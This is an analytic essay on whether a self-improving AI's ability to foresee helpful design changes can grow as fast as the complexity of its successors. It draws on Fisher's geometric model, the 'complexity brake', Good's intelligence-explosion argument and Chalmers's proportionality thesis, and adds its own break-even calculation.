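# Whether a self-improving AI's foresight grows as fast as its own complexity

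## Why design is said to escape the cost of complexity, and on what condition

A self-improver is an AI system, or a group of them, that designs changes to itself or designs its own successor. People have argued since the 1960s about how far such a system could go. If each version is a better designer than the last, improvements could compound and take the system well past human ability. But each version may also be harder to improve than the last, which could slow or stall progress. If both are true, the outcome depends on which effect is larger.

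Evolutionary biologists have a precise version of the second effect, which they call the cost of complexity. Complexity here means the number of features of a design that must fit together for it to work. The more such features an organism has, the less likely a random change is to improve it, and the more slowly it adapts. Engineers don't make changes at random, so they seem to escape this cost. But they escape it only while they understand what they are changing, which is why the biology is relevant to self-improving AI.

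### Random changes

The underlying analogy comes from the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher, who in 1930 compared a well-adapted organism to a microscope in sharp focus. Suppose the microscope has many knobs, which control the position of each lens, its tilt, and so on, and someone who knows no optics turns every knob at random. Large turns will almost certainly blur the image, while tiny ones have nearly an even chance of sharpening it but hardly change it.

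Fisher turned this into geometry. Each of an organism's n traits has its own axis, so the organism is a point in n-dimensional space. A second point, the optimum, represents the best possible combination of traits, and fitness depends only on the distance z between the two. A mutation moves the organism a distance r in a random direction, so it shifts every trait a little (an assumption biologists call universal pleiotropy). The mutation helps if it brings the organism closer to the optimum.

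In three dimensions, a random step one-fifth as long as the remaining distance to the optimum helps 45% of the time. With many traits, the chance is roughly the area under the standard normal curve beyond x = r√n/(2z), where r is the length of the step, n is the number of traits and z is the remaining distance. *Genotypic Complexity of Fisher's Geometric Model* (Hwang, Park and Krug, 2017) restates this result. For the same step, the chance is 16% with 100 traits, 2.3% with 400 and about one in 740 with 900. It falls because in a space of many dimensions almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to the one that leads to the optimum.

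Real mutations partly fit this pattern. In *The distribution of fitness effects of nonsynonymous mutations varies phylogenetically across animals*, Lin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) estimated that 22% to 47% of new protein-altering mutations are strongly harmful in the mammals they examined, compared with at most 5.4% in insects and birds. The mammals' smaller populations may explain part of the difference.

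Fisher's result covers only the chance that a change helps. In 2000 the evolutionary geneticist H. Allen Orr worked out how fast a population would actually adapt. arzwa (2021), in *Fisher's geometric model and the cost of complexity*, a set of notes for a reading group at Ghent University, goes through the derivation. The speed is a product of four things: the rate at which mutations arise, the chance that a mutation helps, the chance that a helpful mutation spreads through the population before bad luck eliminates it, and the distance gained when it does. With time counted in mutations, the result is

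dz/dt ≈ −(2r²/n) · M(x) · z

where M(x) is a quantity that shrinks as x grows, and x grows with the number of traits.

The 1/n factor arises because a typical helpful mutation closes a distance proportional to 1/√n. This slows adaptation in two ways, since each mutation makes less progress and a mutation with a small benefit is less likely to spread. The excerpts from Orr's paper in senecio7 (2012) give each effect as about n^(−1/2). M(x) slows adaptation further, so the rate falls at least as fast as 1/n. With the step used above, going from 100 traits to 400 slows adaptation about fifty-fold, by a factor of 4 from the 1/n and a factor of 13 from M(x). Even if mutations always came in the best size, which itself shrinks as 1/√n, the rate would fall as 1/n².

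Later genetic data suggest that real organisms lose less than this. Wang, Liao and Zhang reported in 2010, as quoted by senecio7 (2011), that most genes appreciably alter only a tiny fraction of an organism's traits, and that adaptation should be fastest at intermediate complexity. In *Gene-level complexity explains genome-wide variation in the distribution of fitness effects*, Yıldırım and James (2026) found slower adaptation in mice and fruit flies than in yeast, but within each genome the rate tended to peak at genes of intermediate complexity.

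### Chosen changes

Part of the cost of complexity that Orr describes arises only in populations, where a beneficial mutation can be lost by chance. An engineer who turned a microscope's knobs at random, checked the image and undid every turn that made it worse would keep every good change. Fisher's geometry would still apply, however, and with small turns the average gain per attempt would still fall as 1/√n, where n is the number of knobs.

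A designer escapes the rest of this cost by choosing each change for its expected effect. An optician, for example, looks at the blur, works out which lens is causing it and turns its knob the right way. In Fisher's space, a step aimed straight at the optimum reduces the distance to it by the step's full length, whether the design has 3 features or 3 million. The optician has foresight, the ability to tell before trying a change whether and how much it will help. Foresight comes in degrees, and one way to measure it is the angle between the step a designer proposes and the best available step.

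Now hand the same optician an instrument with ten times as many knobs, most of them of unfamiliar kinds. The optician is as skilled as before but has less foresight. Some of the twists will be guesses, and to the extent that they are guesses, Fisher's odds apply again. For a self-improver the difficulty takes the form of a short argument:

1. A designer escapes the cost of complexity only while the designer's understanding keeps up with the design, well enough to tell which changes will help.
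2. An improved AI is a more complex design than the one it replaces.
3. So understanding that was good enough for one version gives less foresight about the next.
4. So a self-improver keeps its escape only if its understanding grows too, and grows fast enough.

Premise 2 is the easiest to attack. Some improvements remove parts, and a neural network with ten times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) need not have ten times as many features that must fit together. The number of features is also only a rough guide to difficulty, since a design with few interlocking features can still be awkward to improve. Hwang and colleagues found that, even in Fisher's own model, the number of traits (n) does not generally track the ruggedness of the landscape, meaning how many separate peaks a population could get stuck on. They warn that calling n "complexity" can mislead.

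Premise 1 also leaves open how much of the design a designer has to understand. If the design divides into modules that barely affect one another, understanding one module may be enough to improve it. These two points don't remove the worry, but they mean that anyone using the argument has to say which features are multiplying and why a designer would need to know about them.

### The complexity brake

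The best-known form of the worry comes from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves. In 2011 they published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in MIT Technology Review to dispute Ray Kurzweil's forecast that machine intelligence would escape human control and comprehension by 2045. AI Impacts, in *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, breaks their argument into steps. Faster hardware is not enough, because somebody has to supply the software. The software would have to come from a detailed science of the brain, a copy of a brain, or something equivalent to a brain built from scratch. Copying a brain requires a good account of how the copied parts behave, so it also depends on the science. Allen and Greaves argue that this science runs into what they call the complexity brake: the further researchers go in understanding a natural system, the more specialized the knowledge they need and the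 more complicated their theories become.

They expect this because of how brains differ from computers. A computer's memory consists of billions of identical transistors in regular arrays, so someone who understands one transistor understands nearly all of them. In the brain, by their account, evolution and environment have refined each circuit individually, so learning how one works is little help in understanding the next. They conclude, in a passage Arnold Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, that understanding the brain is getting harder as scientists learn more. Kling, an economist, thinks the same is true of cancer and macroeconomics.

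AI Impacts points out that the article contains no measurements. Slow progress and a long way to go do not by themselves show that researchers will miss a particular date. Judging that would require comparable figures for how fast brain science and AI were advancing and how far each had to go. Readers of Kling's post also disagreed about whether theories really do keep getting more complicated. One objected that the world looked hopelessly complex until Newton simplified it, and another answered that Newton had mostly uncovered complexity that nobody knew was there. Both are partly right, because Newton's laws made many separate facts predictable from a few principles, which is what a designer wants from a theory, but also opened up problems that physicists are still working on. The first effect matters more for foresight, since a designer needs to predict the results of a change and can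 live with unanswered questions elsewhere.

Allen and Greaves wrote in their article that nobody could create the software for a singularity without a scientifically deep understanding of cognition, in a sentence that knoxa quotes in *Existential risk from AI*. But the large language models of the 2020s came from training neural networks on enormous amounts of text, and no deep science of cognition came first. So the brake did not take effect where Allen and Greaves expected. It may still take effect one step later, when the AI itself has to be understood.

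Even there, the brake and the numbered argument describe different problems. Neuroscientists need more effort for each further piece of understanding, though the human brain doesn't grow more complex as they study it. A self-improver could face that rising effort and also a design that gets bigger with every round. But Allen and Greaves assume that the researchers stay equally clever, while a self-improver's researchers might get cleverer.

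### Good's argument

That last point is much older than the brake. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. He argued that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would be better at it than people are and could design even better machines. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Vinge (1993) quotes the passage at length in *Technological Singularity*.

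Good writes in his summary of the paper that people need to understand more about the human brain, or human thought, or both, to design such a machine. He agrees with Allen and Greaves on this point. He expected the first machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry whose behavior his own theory would only partly explain. After that, he leaves the work of understanding to the machines, asking, "Who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

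The standard reply to the numbered argument is that, although the design gets more complex with each generation, the designer is the previous generation of the same system and gets better too. A human team stays roughly as intelligent while the machine it works on gets more complex, but a self-improving system has a more capable designer in each round. If its new abilities include design, the process is recursive self-improvement, in which each gain also makes the system better at finding the next one.

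The reply is correct, and it seriously weakens any argument that treats the designer as fixed, but it supports less than Good concluded from it. He defined his machine as a better designer than any human, so it can design better machines than humans can. This does not guarantee that it can design a machine better than itself by a worthwhile margin, or that its successor can do so again when the design is harder. An explosion requires a large enough improvement in design ability at every step, an assumption that the philosopher David Chalmers later isolated as the proportionality thesis. If the understanding a self-improver needs grows faster than the understanding it has, it will eventually need more than it has, however far ahead of people the first machine starts.

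So the reply turns premise 4 into a race between two growth rates. The writer Ramez Naam has put numbers on how a self-improver could lose it, in a passage that Gwern quotes. Suppose that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. Then, Naam says, an AI twice as intelligent as the entire team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. (Twice the ability copes with twice the difficulty, and the square root of 2 is about 70% of 2.)

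The arithmetic understates what the AI can do, because it assumes that a designer of intelligence 1 can just manage a mind of intelligence 1, when in the example a team of intelligence 1 has already built a mind of intelligence 2. If difficulty rises with the square of intelligence, the team coped with a difficulty of 4. An AI with twice the team's ability can then cope with a difficulty of 8, and builds a successor of intelligence 2.8. The next one reaches about 3.4 and the one after that about 3.7. Every designer is better than the one before, but the series approaches 4 without ever passing it. If difficulty rises only in proportion to intelligence, the same starting point gives 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on without limit.

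## Stating the condition in numbers

Naam's example depends on an invented rule for how fast difficulty rises with intelligence. Fisher's model gives a better starting point, a number that an experimenter could measure in a real designer and track across generations. The derivation below is this report's own and uses only the geometry of a triangle. Its central result has a published counterpart in optimization theory.

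### Directional accuracy

Suppose a design lies at distance d from the optimum (the distance written z above), and a designer proposes a change that moves it a distance r. Let c be the cosine of the angle between that change and the straight line to the optimum. This is the designer's directional accuracy. It is 1 for perfect aim, 0 for a change at right angles to the best one, and negative for a change that points away. By the law of cosines the change cuts the squared distance by

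2rdc − r²

The cut is largest when r = cd, where it equals c²d². So a designer can remove at most a share c² of the squared distance in one step, and the worse the aim, the shorter the step should be. A designer who overestimates c takes too long a step and removes less. At c = 0.7, a step of the full length d removes 40% of the squared distance instead of the possible 49%. At c = 0.5 the same step leaves the distance unchanged, and below that it makes the design worse.

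A random direction in n dimensions has an average c² of 1/n, because its squared cosines with n perpendicular axes add up to 1 and no axis is special. arzwa shows that √n·c closely follows a standard normal curve once n reaches about 10. With 100 features, about two-thirds of random directions have a c between −0.1 and 0.1, and a c of 0.7 or more would turn up less than once in a trillion tries. Even the 1/n figure overstates how well blind search does, because half of all random directions point away from the optimum, and the searcher has to discover this, reverse direction and choose the right step length.

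The published counterpart is Cheng, Wu and Zhu's *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms* (2021). They studied methods that improve a design only by testing it, and proved that for smooth, bowl-shaped problems, the guaranteed progress per step rises with the expected squared cosine of the angle between the step and the steepest direction.

Whether a self-improver slows down depends on how c changes as n grows. Suppose c falls as n^(−a). If a = 0, complexity does not slow the designer. If a = 1/2, c² falls as 1/n, exactly as in blind search. Such a designer may stay ahead of random guessing by a constant factor, but it slows down at the same rate. For values in between, complexity slows the designer less than it slows blind search. The table shows the share of the squared distance that one step removes.

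| Features (n) | Blind search | c stays at 0.7 | c starts at 0.7 and halves with each tenfold rise in n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 49% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 49% | 12% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 49% | 3% |

The last column corresponds to an a of about 0.3. At 100 features, that designer removes 49 times as much of the squared distance per step as blind search does, and at 10,000 features about 300 times as much. Its lead over blind search grows, but its own progress slows. It needs one step to halve the squared distance at 100 features and about 22 steps at 10,000, where blind search needs about 6,900. Evidence that an AI improves its own design far faster than evolution would is therefore not enough to show that it will keep up its pace.

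### The break-even rate

So far the designer's skill has stayed fixed. Let S stand for skill, and suppose that

c = k · S^b · n^(−a)

where k is a constant and b is the rate at which skill turns into accuracy. With b = 0.5, for example, a designer needs four times the skill to aim twice as well. If each generation multiplies complexity by g and skill by s, accuracy changes by a factor of s^b · g^(−a). It holds steady when

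s = g^(a/b)

This is the break-even rate, the growth in skill per generation that just offsets the growth in complexity.

With the illustrative values g = 10, a = 0.3 and b = 0.5, the break-even rate is 10^0.6, or about 4. If a self-improver's skill only doubles each generation, it loses about 30% of its accuracy each time, and the share of the gap it closes per step falls from 49% to 25%, 12% and then 6%. If its skill rises fivefold each generation, accuracy climbs from 0.7 to 0.98 in three generations. Accuracy can't exceed 1, so any further speed-up after that has to come from something else, such as faster work.

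The required growth in skill is very sensitive to a/b. If b is 0.25, skill has to grow sixteenfold per generation. If instead a is 0.1, perhaps because the design divides neatly into modules, growth of 60% is enough, and if a is 0, skill doesn't need to grow at all.

Skill has no natural unit, but the choice of scale matters less than it seems. For example, replacing a skill score with its square halves b but also squares the measured growth, so the conclusion stays the same. An experimenter can also leave S out, have each version propose changes to its successor, and check whether c declines. They need the exponents only to forecast versions that nobody has built yet.

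### What to count as complexity

It seems the choice of n could decide the whole question. Suppose a new model has ten times as many parameters as its predecessor, but the code that trains it is only 10% longer. If n is the number of parameters, g = 10 and the break-even rate is 4. If n is description length, here the length of the training code, g = 1.1 and the break-even rate is 1.06. A self-improver whose skill doubles therefore falls short of the break-even rate when n counts parameters, but easily exceeds it when n is description length.

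But this comparison mistakenly uses the same a for both measures. If accuracy halves between two generations of equal skill, it halves however we count the features, so a is 0.3 for parameters and about 7.3 for code length. The factor g^a is the loss of accuracy when skill stays constant, and it doesn't depend on the unit. The conclusion reverses when someone takes g from one measure and a from another, or a from Fisher's theory and n from a parameter count.

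For large neural networks, that last combination gives badly wrong answers. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added random noise to the parameters of language models ranging from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The share of random changes that raised accuracy by any given margin rose steadily with model size, whereas it should have fallen if each parameter were one of Fisher's traits. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) also suggests that parameters are the wrong thing to count. On one language task, adjusting a model along 200 random directions achieved 90% of the performance of adjusting every parameter. Larger models tended to need fewer directions.

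Neither result shows that larger models are easier to improve as a whole. The helpful changes that Gan and Isola found were mostly specialized, improving one task and making others worse, and larger models had more specialized ones. Many of those changes don't count as improvements if a successor has to be better at mathematics without getting worse at chemistry or programming. The effect also depends on the task. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the search with 300 random changes per model and found improvements on grade-school mathematics in 12 of 18 models. It found no improvements in any model on the three behaviors that only a narrow range of parameter settings could produce.

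A better count gives each direction a weight according to how much a change in it affects the result. Tenaillon (2014), in *The Utility of Fisher’s Geometric Model in Evolutionary Genetics*, describes an "effective number of dimensions" of this kind, which comes to

n_e = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If 10,000 features all have the same weight, n_e is 10,000. If ten of them have a weight of 1 and the rest have a weight of 0.001, n_e is about 40.

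Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) use the same formula for neural networks in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, with the curvatures of the performance landscape as the formula's weights. They wanted to explain why evolution strategies work on large language models. In this method, a program makes random variants of a model, scores them, and moves the model toward the better ones. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) had shown that 30 variants per step were enough for models with billions of parameters. Dailey and colleagues calculate that in a 7-billion-parameter model, each step moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit in the useful one, a directional accuracy of 1/15,000. The models still improved substantially over 500 steps, because most of the irrelevant movement was in directions that hardly affect performance. If all 7 billion parameters mattered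 equally, 500 such steps would close about two-millionths of the gap.

So for a neural network, both n and c should refer to the directions that matter. These are hard to measure, as biologists have found. Tenaillon collects estimates of the effective number for real organisms, and they depend heavily on the method. One method gives 0.5 for bacteria, 1 for yeast and 3 for a nematode worm, while another gives 10 and 40 for two viruses. A virus is unlikely to be more complex than a worm, and Tenaillon suggests that the first method may instead measure how many traits a single mutation affects.

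Counting parts can also be a poor way to measure complexity. *The emergence of complexity and restricted pleiotropy in adapting networks* points out that the multicellular alga Volvox has as many genes as a single-celled relative. Tenaillon describes an experiment in which small neural networks of various sizes evolved to fit either simple or complicated curves. Their effective number of dimensions depended more on the curve than on the size of the network. This suggests considering how demanding a successor's job is before considering its size.

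### What to count as foresight

Directional accuracy is hard to observe directly because nobody knows where the optimum is. Experimenters instead measure whether a designer correctly predicts the sign of a change's effect, the ranking of several changes, or the size of each effect. The same designer can score very differently on these three measures.

If all features matter equally, their effects add up, and a designer guesses whether to turn each one up or down, then c in a large design is about 2p − 1, where p is the fraction of guesses that are right. An accuracy of 85% gives a c of 0.7, and an accuracy of 55% gives a c of 0.1. Even a c of 0.1 closes 1% of the gap per step at any n, which is a hundred times the rate of blind search at 10,000 features. So even weak foresight keeps added complexity from slowing progress if it stays equally good for every feature that the design adds. In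 the last column of the table above, the sixteenfold fall from 49% to 3% corresponds to a fall in sign accuracy from 85% to 59%. Someone who saw only the sign accuracy could easily mistake this slowdown for a modest decline.

Recent data show a similar gap between measures. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five AI models could predict how much each of a set of ideas would change a test score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of ideas, and the worst, Kimi K3, did so for 69%. Their R² values, which measure the share of variation that predictions and outcomes have in common, were 0.49 and 0.13. Under a simple statistical model, the idea that a designer ranks highest delivers √R² of the gain from the best idea on the list, with both gains measured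 from the average idea. That is 70% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 36% for Kimi K3, so Kimi K3 would get about half as much from its first choice, although its accuracy on the direction of change was only 13 percentage points lower.

The square root of R² is a correlation, which is the cosine between the list of predicted effects and the list of actual ones. It would nearly equal c if every idea on the list changed a different feature, the effects added up, and the designer moved each feature in proportion to its predicted effect. Real lists of ideas don't meet these conditions, so Claude Opus 5.5's 0.7 is not equivalent to the 0.7 in the table. Still, correlation is the closest common measure to c.

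Errors in the predicted size of an effect matter less for choosing a direction. A designer who predicts half the true effect of every change still ranks the changes perfectly and has a c of 1. But when each trial costs money, that designer will reject changes worth making. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) therefore scores predictions both by the average size of their errors and by how well they rank the options.

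### One peak and smooth slopes

Fisher's model has a single optimum, and a designer with perfect aim reaches it and stops. Open-ended self-improvement needs higher optima, which presumably come from adding features. The model doesn't predict how much higher they are, or how far from the new optimum a successor starts. A steady c therefore means only that the designer keeps closing the same share of the distance to the optimum, however large that distance is.

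Real designs can also have many peaks, even when the underlying landscape has only one, if the available changes come in fixed sizes. Tenaillon describes mutations that each helped an organism by reducing the expression of a burdensome foreign gene, but that together reduced it too far. Hwang and colleagues calculated that, in Fisher's model, the number of combinations that no single change can improve generally grows exponentially with the number of available changes, and can do so even with only one trait. A designer stuck at such a combination may predict the effect of every single change correctly and still need to foresee the effect of several at once. Directional accuracy doesn't measure that ability, because it concerns only one step.

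The slopes are not smooth either. When Dailey and colleagues gradually moved a model's parameters along a line, its score on Sudoku puzzles jittered over distances much shorter than a normal step. Very small test changes produced more variants that beat the original, but training on them went worse because the jitter hid which directions were good. Very large changes also failed because the score no longer reflected the slope at the starting point.

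### Tests in place of foresight

The model also leaves out the work of testing. A designer who can't predict which change will help can test several, and if each test takes little enough work, this does as well as foresight. According to Cheng and colleagues, a designer who measures the slope along q random directions and combines the results in the best way gets an average squared accuracy of q/n. Matching a designer with a c of 0.7 therefore takes 49 tests per step at 100 features and 4,900 at 10,000. If the work per test also grows in proportion to the number of features, each tenfold rise in complexity multiplies the work per step by a hundred.

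Foresight and tests can be combined. If the designer's own proposal has a squared accuracy of D, adding q random tests raises the average to

D + q(1 − D)/(n − 1)

For the designer who has slipped to 3% at 10,000 features, the proposal alone is worth about 300 random tests. But getting back to 49% takes about 4,740 tests, only 160 fewer than a designer with no foresight would need. Bad foresight does little harm, though, if the designer checks it. Cheng and colleagues prove that the combined method does at least as well per step as random tests alone, using one extra test.

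Better search methods can't remove the dependence on n in general. According to *Zeroth-Order Regularized Optimization (ZORO)* (2020), the number of tests has to grow in proportion to the number of dimensions for a broad class of smooth problems, unless only a few features matter at any point. Training software can also find a direction without these tests, by calculating gradients for all of a network's parameters at once.

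A designer gains much more by combining the results of all the tests than by keeping only the best one. The best of 30 random directions has an average squared accuracy of a little over 4/n, while a combination of all 30 reaches 30/n. Dailey and colleagues compared the two methods on a language model learning Sudoku, and the combination did clearly better. For most of that training, all 30 variants were worse than the model they came from, but the program still learned from them because the less bad variants pointed in better directions. So a designer can make steady progress even when no variant improves on the current model. The training took 500 steps with 30 variants each, all scored on 800 puzzles, which makes 12 million answers. That is practical for small puzzles, but not if each trial means training a new frontier model.

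Most research works by choosing the best candidate from a list, and this method gains even less from extra trials. If the candidates' scores follow a normal curve, the best of 100 is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 10,000 is 3.9 above it. Running a hundred times as many trials therefore multiplies the gain by about 1.5, as does raising the correlation between test score and true value from 0.4 to 0.6.

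Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, found an even steeper exchange rate in a model of drug discovery, where good candidates are rare. A change of 0.1 in the correlation between a laboratory test and results in patients could offset a tenfold or even hundredfold change in the number of compounds tested. They suggest that the tests may have become worse predictors, which might help explain why the cost of each new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010 while laboratory methods became far faster. A self-improver that tries out ideas on small models faces the same risk, since thousands of runs will help very little if the ideas that work best in small models don't also work best in the full-size successor.

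## Judging whether better designers build proportionately better designers

Nothing so far shows that a self-improver would meet the break-even rate. The most careful argument that it would is in David Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010). He restates Good's argument for an intelligence explosion as a series of explicit steps, so readers can see which of them is doubtful.

### Chalmers's argument

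Chalmers writes AI+ for an AI more intelligent than any human, and AI++ for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. AI₁ is the first AI+, and AI₀ is its designer, human or artificial. The difference in intelligence between them is δ, and a system counts as significantly more intelligent than another if it is ahead by at least δ. Slightly rearranged, the argument runs:

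1. AI₁ is significantly more intelligent than AI₀.
2. A significantly more intelligent designer can build a system significantly more intelligent than anything the lesser designer can build.
3. AI₀ was able to build AI₁. So AI₁ can build a system significantly more intelligent than itself, AI₂.
4. The same reasoning leads to AI₃, AI₄ and so on, and enough steps of size δ add up to AI++.

This covers only what each system can build. Disasters, shortages or a decision to stop could still end the series, and Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is a lack of will or active prevention.

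Step 2 depends on the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the most crucial assumption in the argument. The thesis is stronger than Good's point that a more intelligent machine would be a better designer. Good's point holds in Naam's example, even though the series never passes 4.

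### Strict and loose tracking

Many people doubt that intelligence is a single quantity, so Chalmers also gives a version of his argument that doesn't assume this. He needs only a capacity G, such as programming ability, and a second capacity H that people care about, such as a kind of reasoning. He then defines two ways one capacity can follow another.

G *strictly tracks* H if, whenever system a has more G than system b, H(a)/H(b) is at least G(a)/G(b). An extra 10% of G then comes with at least an extra 10% of H. G *loosely tracks* H if, for any level of H, a high enough level of G guarantees it. Under loose tracking, a small gain in H might take a millionfold gain in G.

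G′ is the highest level of G that a system can build into another system. G is self-amplifying if people can build a system with more G than they have, and if G strictly tracks G′ in all the systems that follow. If the first system has 1.1 times human G, it can build one with at least 1.1 times its own G, and 49 such generations multiply G by more than 100. H also rises, as long as G loosely tracks H.

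Loose tracking between G and G′ would not be enough for an explosion. It holds in Naam's example, where a skilled enough designer could build a mind of any level, but the series never produces that designer. An explosion does not require strict tracking, either. If each system could add only a fixed tenth of the human level, the percentage gains would shrink and strict tracking would fail, but the series would still reach 100 times the human level after 990 generations.

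G′ includes everything that helps a designer produce a better successor, not just foresight, so strict tracking can hold while foresight declines. If a designer's directional accuracy halves from 0.7 to 0.35, it needs about five steps instead of one to halve the squared distance to the optimum. But if it also works ten times as fast, it still finishes in about half the original time.

If predictions become less accurate with each generation, designers can't keep building proportionately better designers for long unless speed or testing keeps compensating for the lost accuracy. With the illustrative exponents used earlier (a = 0.3 and b = 0.5), a 10% gain in skill per generation keeps accuracy from falling only if complexity grows by no more than 17% per generation.

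### The choice of scale

Chalmers points out that if his argument works for one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails for some rescaled version of that measure, perhaps a logarithm. Suppose successive systems score 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Each scores ten times as high as the last, as strict tracking requires. On a logarithmic scale, the same systems score 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the gains shrink from 100% to 50% to 33%, and strict tracking fails.

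To fix this, Chalmers allows only measures that fit the intuitive idea of intelligence, treats δ as a ratio, and defines AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100. Daniel Dennett objected in a published commentary on the paper that people's human point of view will distort any measure they devise. Chalmers replied in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) that such a measure would at least capture something people care about. That is a fair defense of the conclusion's importance, but we can't tell by intuition whether one machine is twice or ten times as intelligent as another.

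The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) gives the real example of chess programs in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Chess researchers usually rate programs on the Elo scale, where progress has been roughly linear. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. On that measure, chess programs have improved exponentially.

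The choice of scale also weakens some of the evidence against proportionality. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, cites a survey in which exponential growth in computing power brought at best linear gains in several fields, including chess and Go as measured by Elo. The linear trend in the two games is partly a product of the Elo scale. His other examples (protein folding, weather forecasts and models of oil reservoirs) don't have this problem, but they all concern the effects of more computing power and don't test whether a better designer builds a better designer.

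Ord shows that if a capability grows to infinity in finite time on one measure, it does so on every measure that is unbounded whenever the first is. But whether growth is faster than exponential can depend on the measure, because a capability can grow that fast while its logarithm does not.

Whether a system can build something better than itself depends only on how the systems rank, so Naam's designers never build anything better than the machine that scores 4, whatever number another scale gives it. An odd enough scale could still make their progress look unlimited. In Ord's example, a system's average time between failures goes to infinity as its reliability reaches 100%.

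### Where the thesis could fail

Chalmers names three ways proportionality could fail: intelligence may have an upper limit, returns may diminish, or intelligence may not correlate with the ability to design.

Chalmers doubts that an upper limit lies close to human intelligence, because it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach one. Selmer Bringsjord argued that a Turing machine could never create a machine that computes more than Turing machines can, and so could never lead to AI++. Chalmers replied that mice, apes and Einstein may all fall within that class, which leaves plenty of room above human intelligence. Marcus Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) considers whether an upper bound would prevent an "intelligence singularity", defined as infinite intelligence in finite time. It would, but AI++ requires only a finite increase in intelligence.

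Ord mentions a ceiling that is more relevant to foresight. A system could struggle with its own growing size or complexity and stop improving well short of any optimal design. This ceiling would come from the designers' limits, so a system could reach it even while far below the physical maximum.

Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious of these obstacles. In his illustration, a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Compounded, these gains total only 21%. Drew McDermott objected in his commentary that such a series of shrinking gains reaches a limit, and the AI researcher Toby Walsh makes the same point in a passage that Roman Yampolskiy quotes in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017).

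Chalmers replied to McDermott that the argument rules out shrinking gains because it defines every step as an improvement of at least δ. This is correct, but the definition only means that AI₅, if it exists, is at least δ better than AI₄. It doesn't guarantee that AI₄ can build an AI₅, and Chalmers accepts that critics can still question whether it can.

He gives a better answer in the original paper, where he weakens the thesis. Proportionality only has to hold for one class of systems whose members can build better members of the same class, for one value of δ, and for a limited number of generations, such as 100. Even within that range, it doesn't have to hold exactly. If gains start at 10% and each is 1% smaller than the one before (10%, 9.9%, 9.8% and so on), G still passes 100 times its starting value, but after 65 generations instead of 49.

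The weaker thesis is much easier to believe, but nobody has identified the class. The argument about complexity suggests looking for designs that a designer can keep improving without having to understand many more interlocking features each time.

Chalmers also considers the worry that small improvements might leave a design stuck on a local peak. He gives two reasons for optimism. First, the space of possible minds has an enormous number of dimensions, so there are many paths through it. Second, a designer can leap to a promising region some distance away. Extra dimensions open up more paths, but in Fisher's model they also make a random step less likely to be an improvement. And a designer can make the leap only if it can predict the combined effect of many changes at once, so the second reason assumes the foresight in question.

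Igor Aleksander's objection comes closest to the question of foresight. He argued that designing something more intelligent than people requires complete self-knowledge and a complete science of the mind. Chalmers replied that copying a brain in detail, artificial evolution or machine learning could each produce AI without such knowledge. Large language models have since supported his point about machine learning. But these methods work because they need so little foresight, so their success is no evidence that foresight grows as fast as complexity. It suggests that a self-improving AI might make substantial progress through training and trials instead.

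Finally, the thesis could fail because a more intelligent system may not be a better designer. In another passage Yampolskiy quotes, Walsh says people who expect a singularity confuse the intelligence to do a task with the capability to improve that intelligence. Chalmers reports a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences, who imagined a "superteacher" better than any existing teacher. Since teaching teachers is part of teaching, the superteacher would train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow.

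Chalmers doubts that better designers build proportionately better designers, because a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who teach 10% better, and the pupils' brains have limited capacity. A defender of the intelligence explosion can answer that an AI designer, unlike a teacher, can enlarge its successor's capacity. This answers the point about brains but doesn't show that a 10% better designer produces a 10% better designer.

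None of the 26 commentaries concentrated on proportionality, and Chalmers called this omission "a mild disappointment". He thought the success of his arguments and the prospects for an intelligence explosion might depend largely on proportionality.

### The comparison with Turing

Chalmers gives two sentences of evidence for proportionality. He says that 10% gains in intellectual capacities would probably lead to breakthroughs, and so to gains of well over 10% in the next generation. He also suggests that the difference in design capacities between Turing and an average human was relatively small, but that Turing designed the computer while the average human would have designed nothing of importance.

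Thorstad regards the remark about breakthroughs as a restatement of the thesis, which leaves one historical comparison as the only support. He objects that this comparison is local because it covers a single point very early in the history of computing, before researchers had used up the easy discoveries. Skeptics grant that returns can be high at that stage, but they doubt that returns stay high through many rounds of self-improvement.

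Thorstad also objects that Chalmers switches from intelligence to design capacity. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but far worse at designing computers. Using "design capacity" throughout doesn't repair the argument, because it is unclear whether Turing's machines could design anything. It is also unclear whether Turing was only slightly better at design than other people, and his design of the computer is a good reason to think he was much better.

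Both of Thorstad's objections are right. The first is weaker against the weakened thesis, which doesn't require proportionality to last indefinitely, but a single early example can't show that it lasts even 50 generations. The second shows that the comparison would need a measure of design ability taken before anyone sees the finished design.

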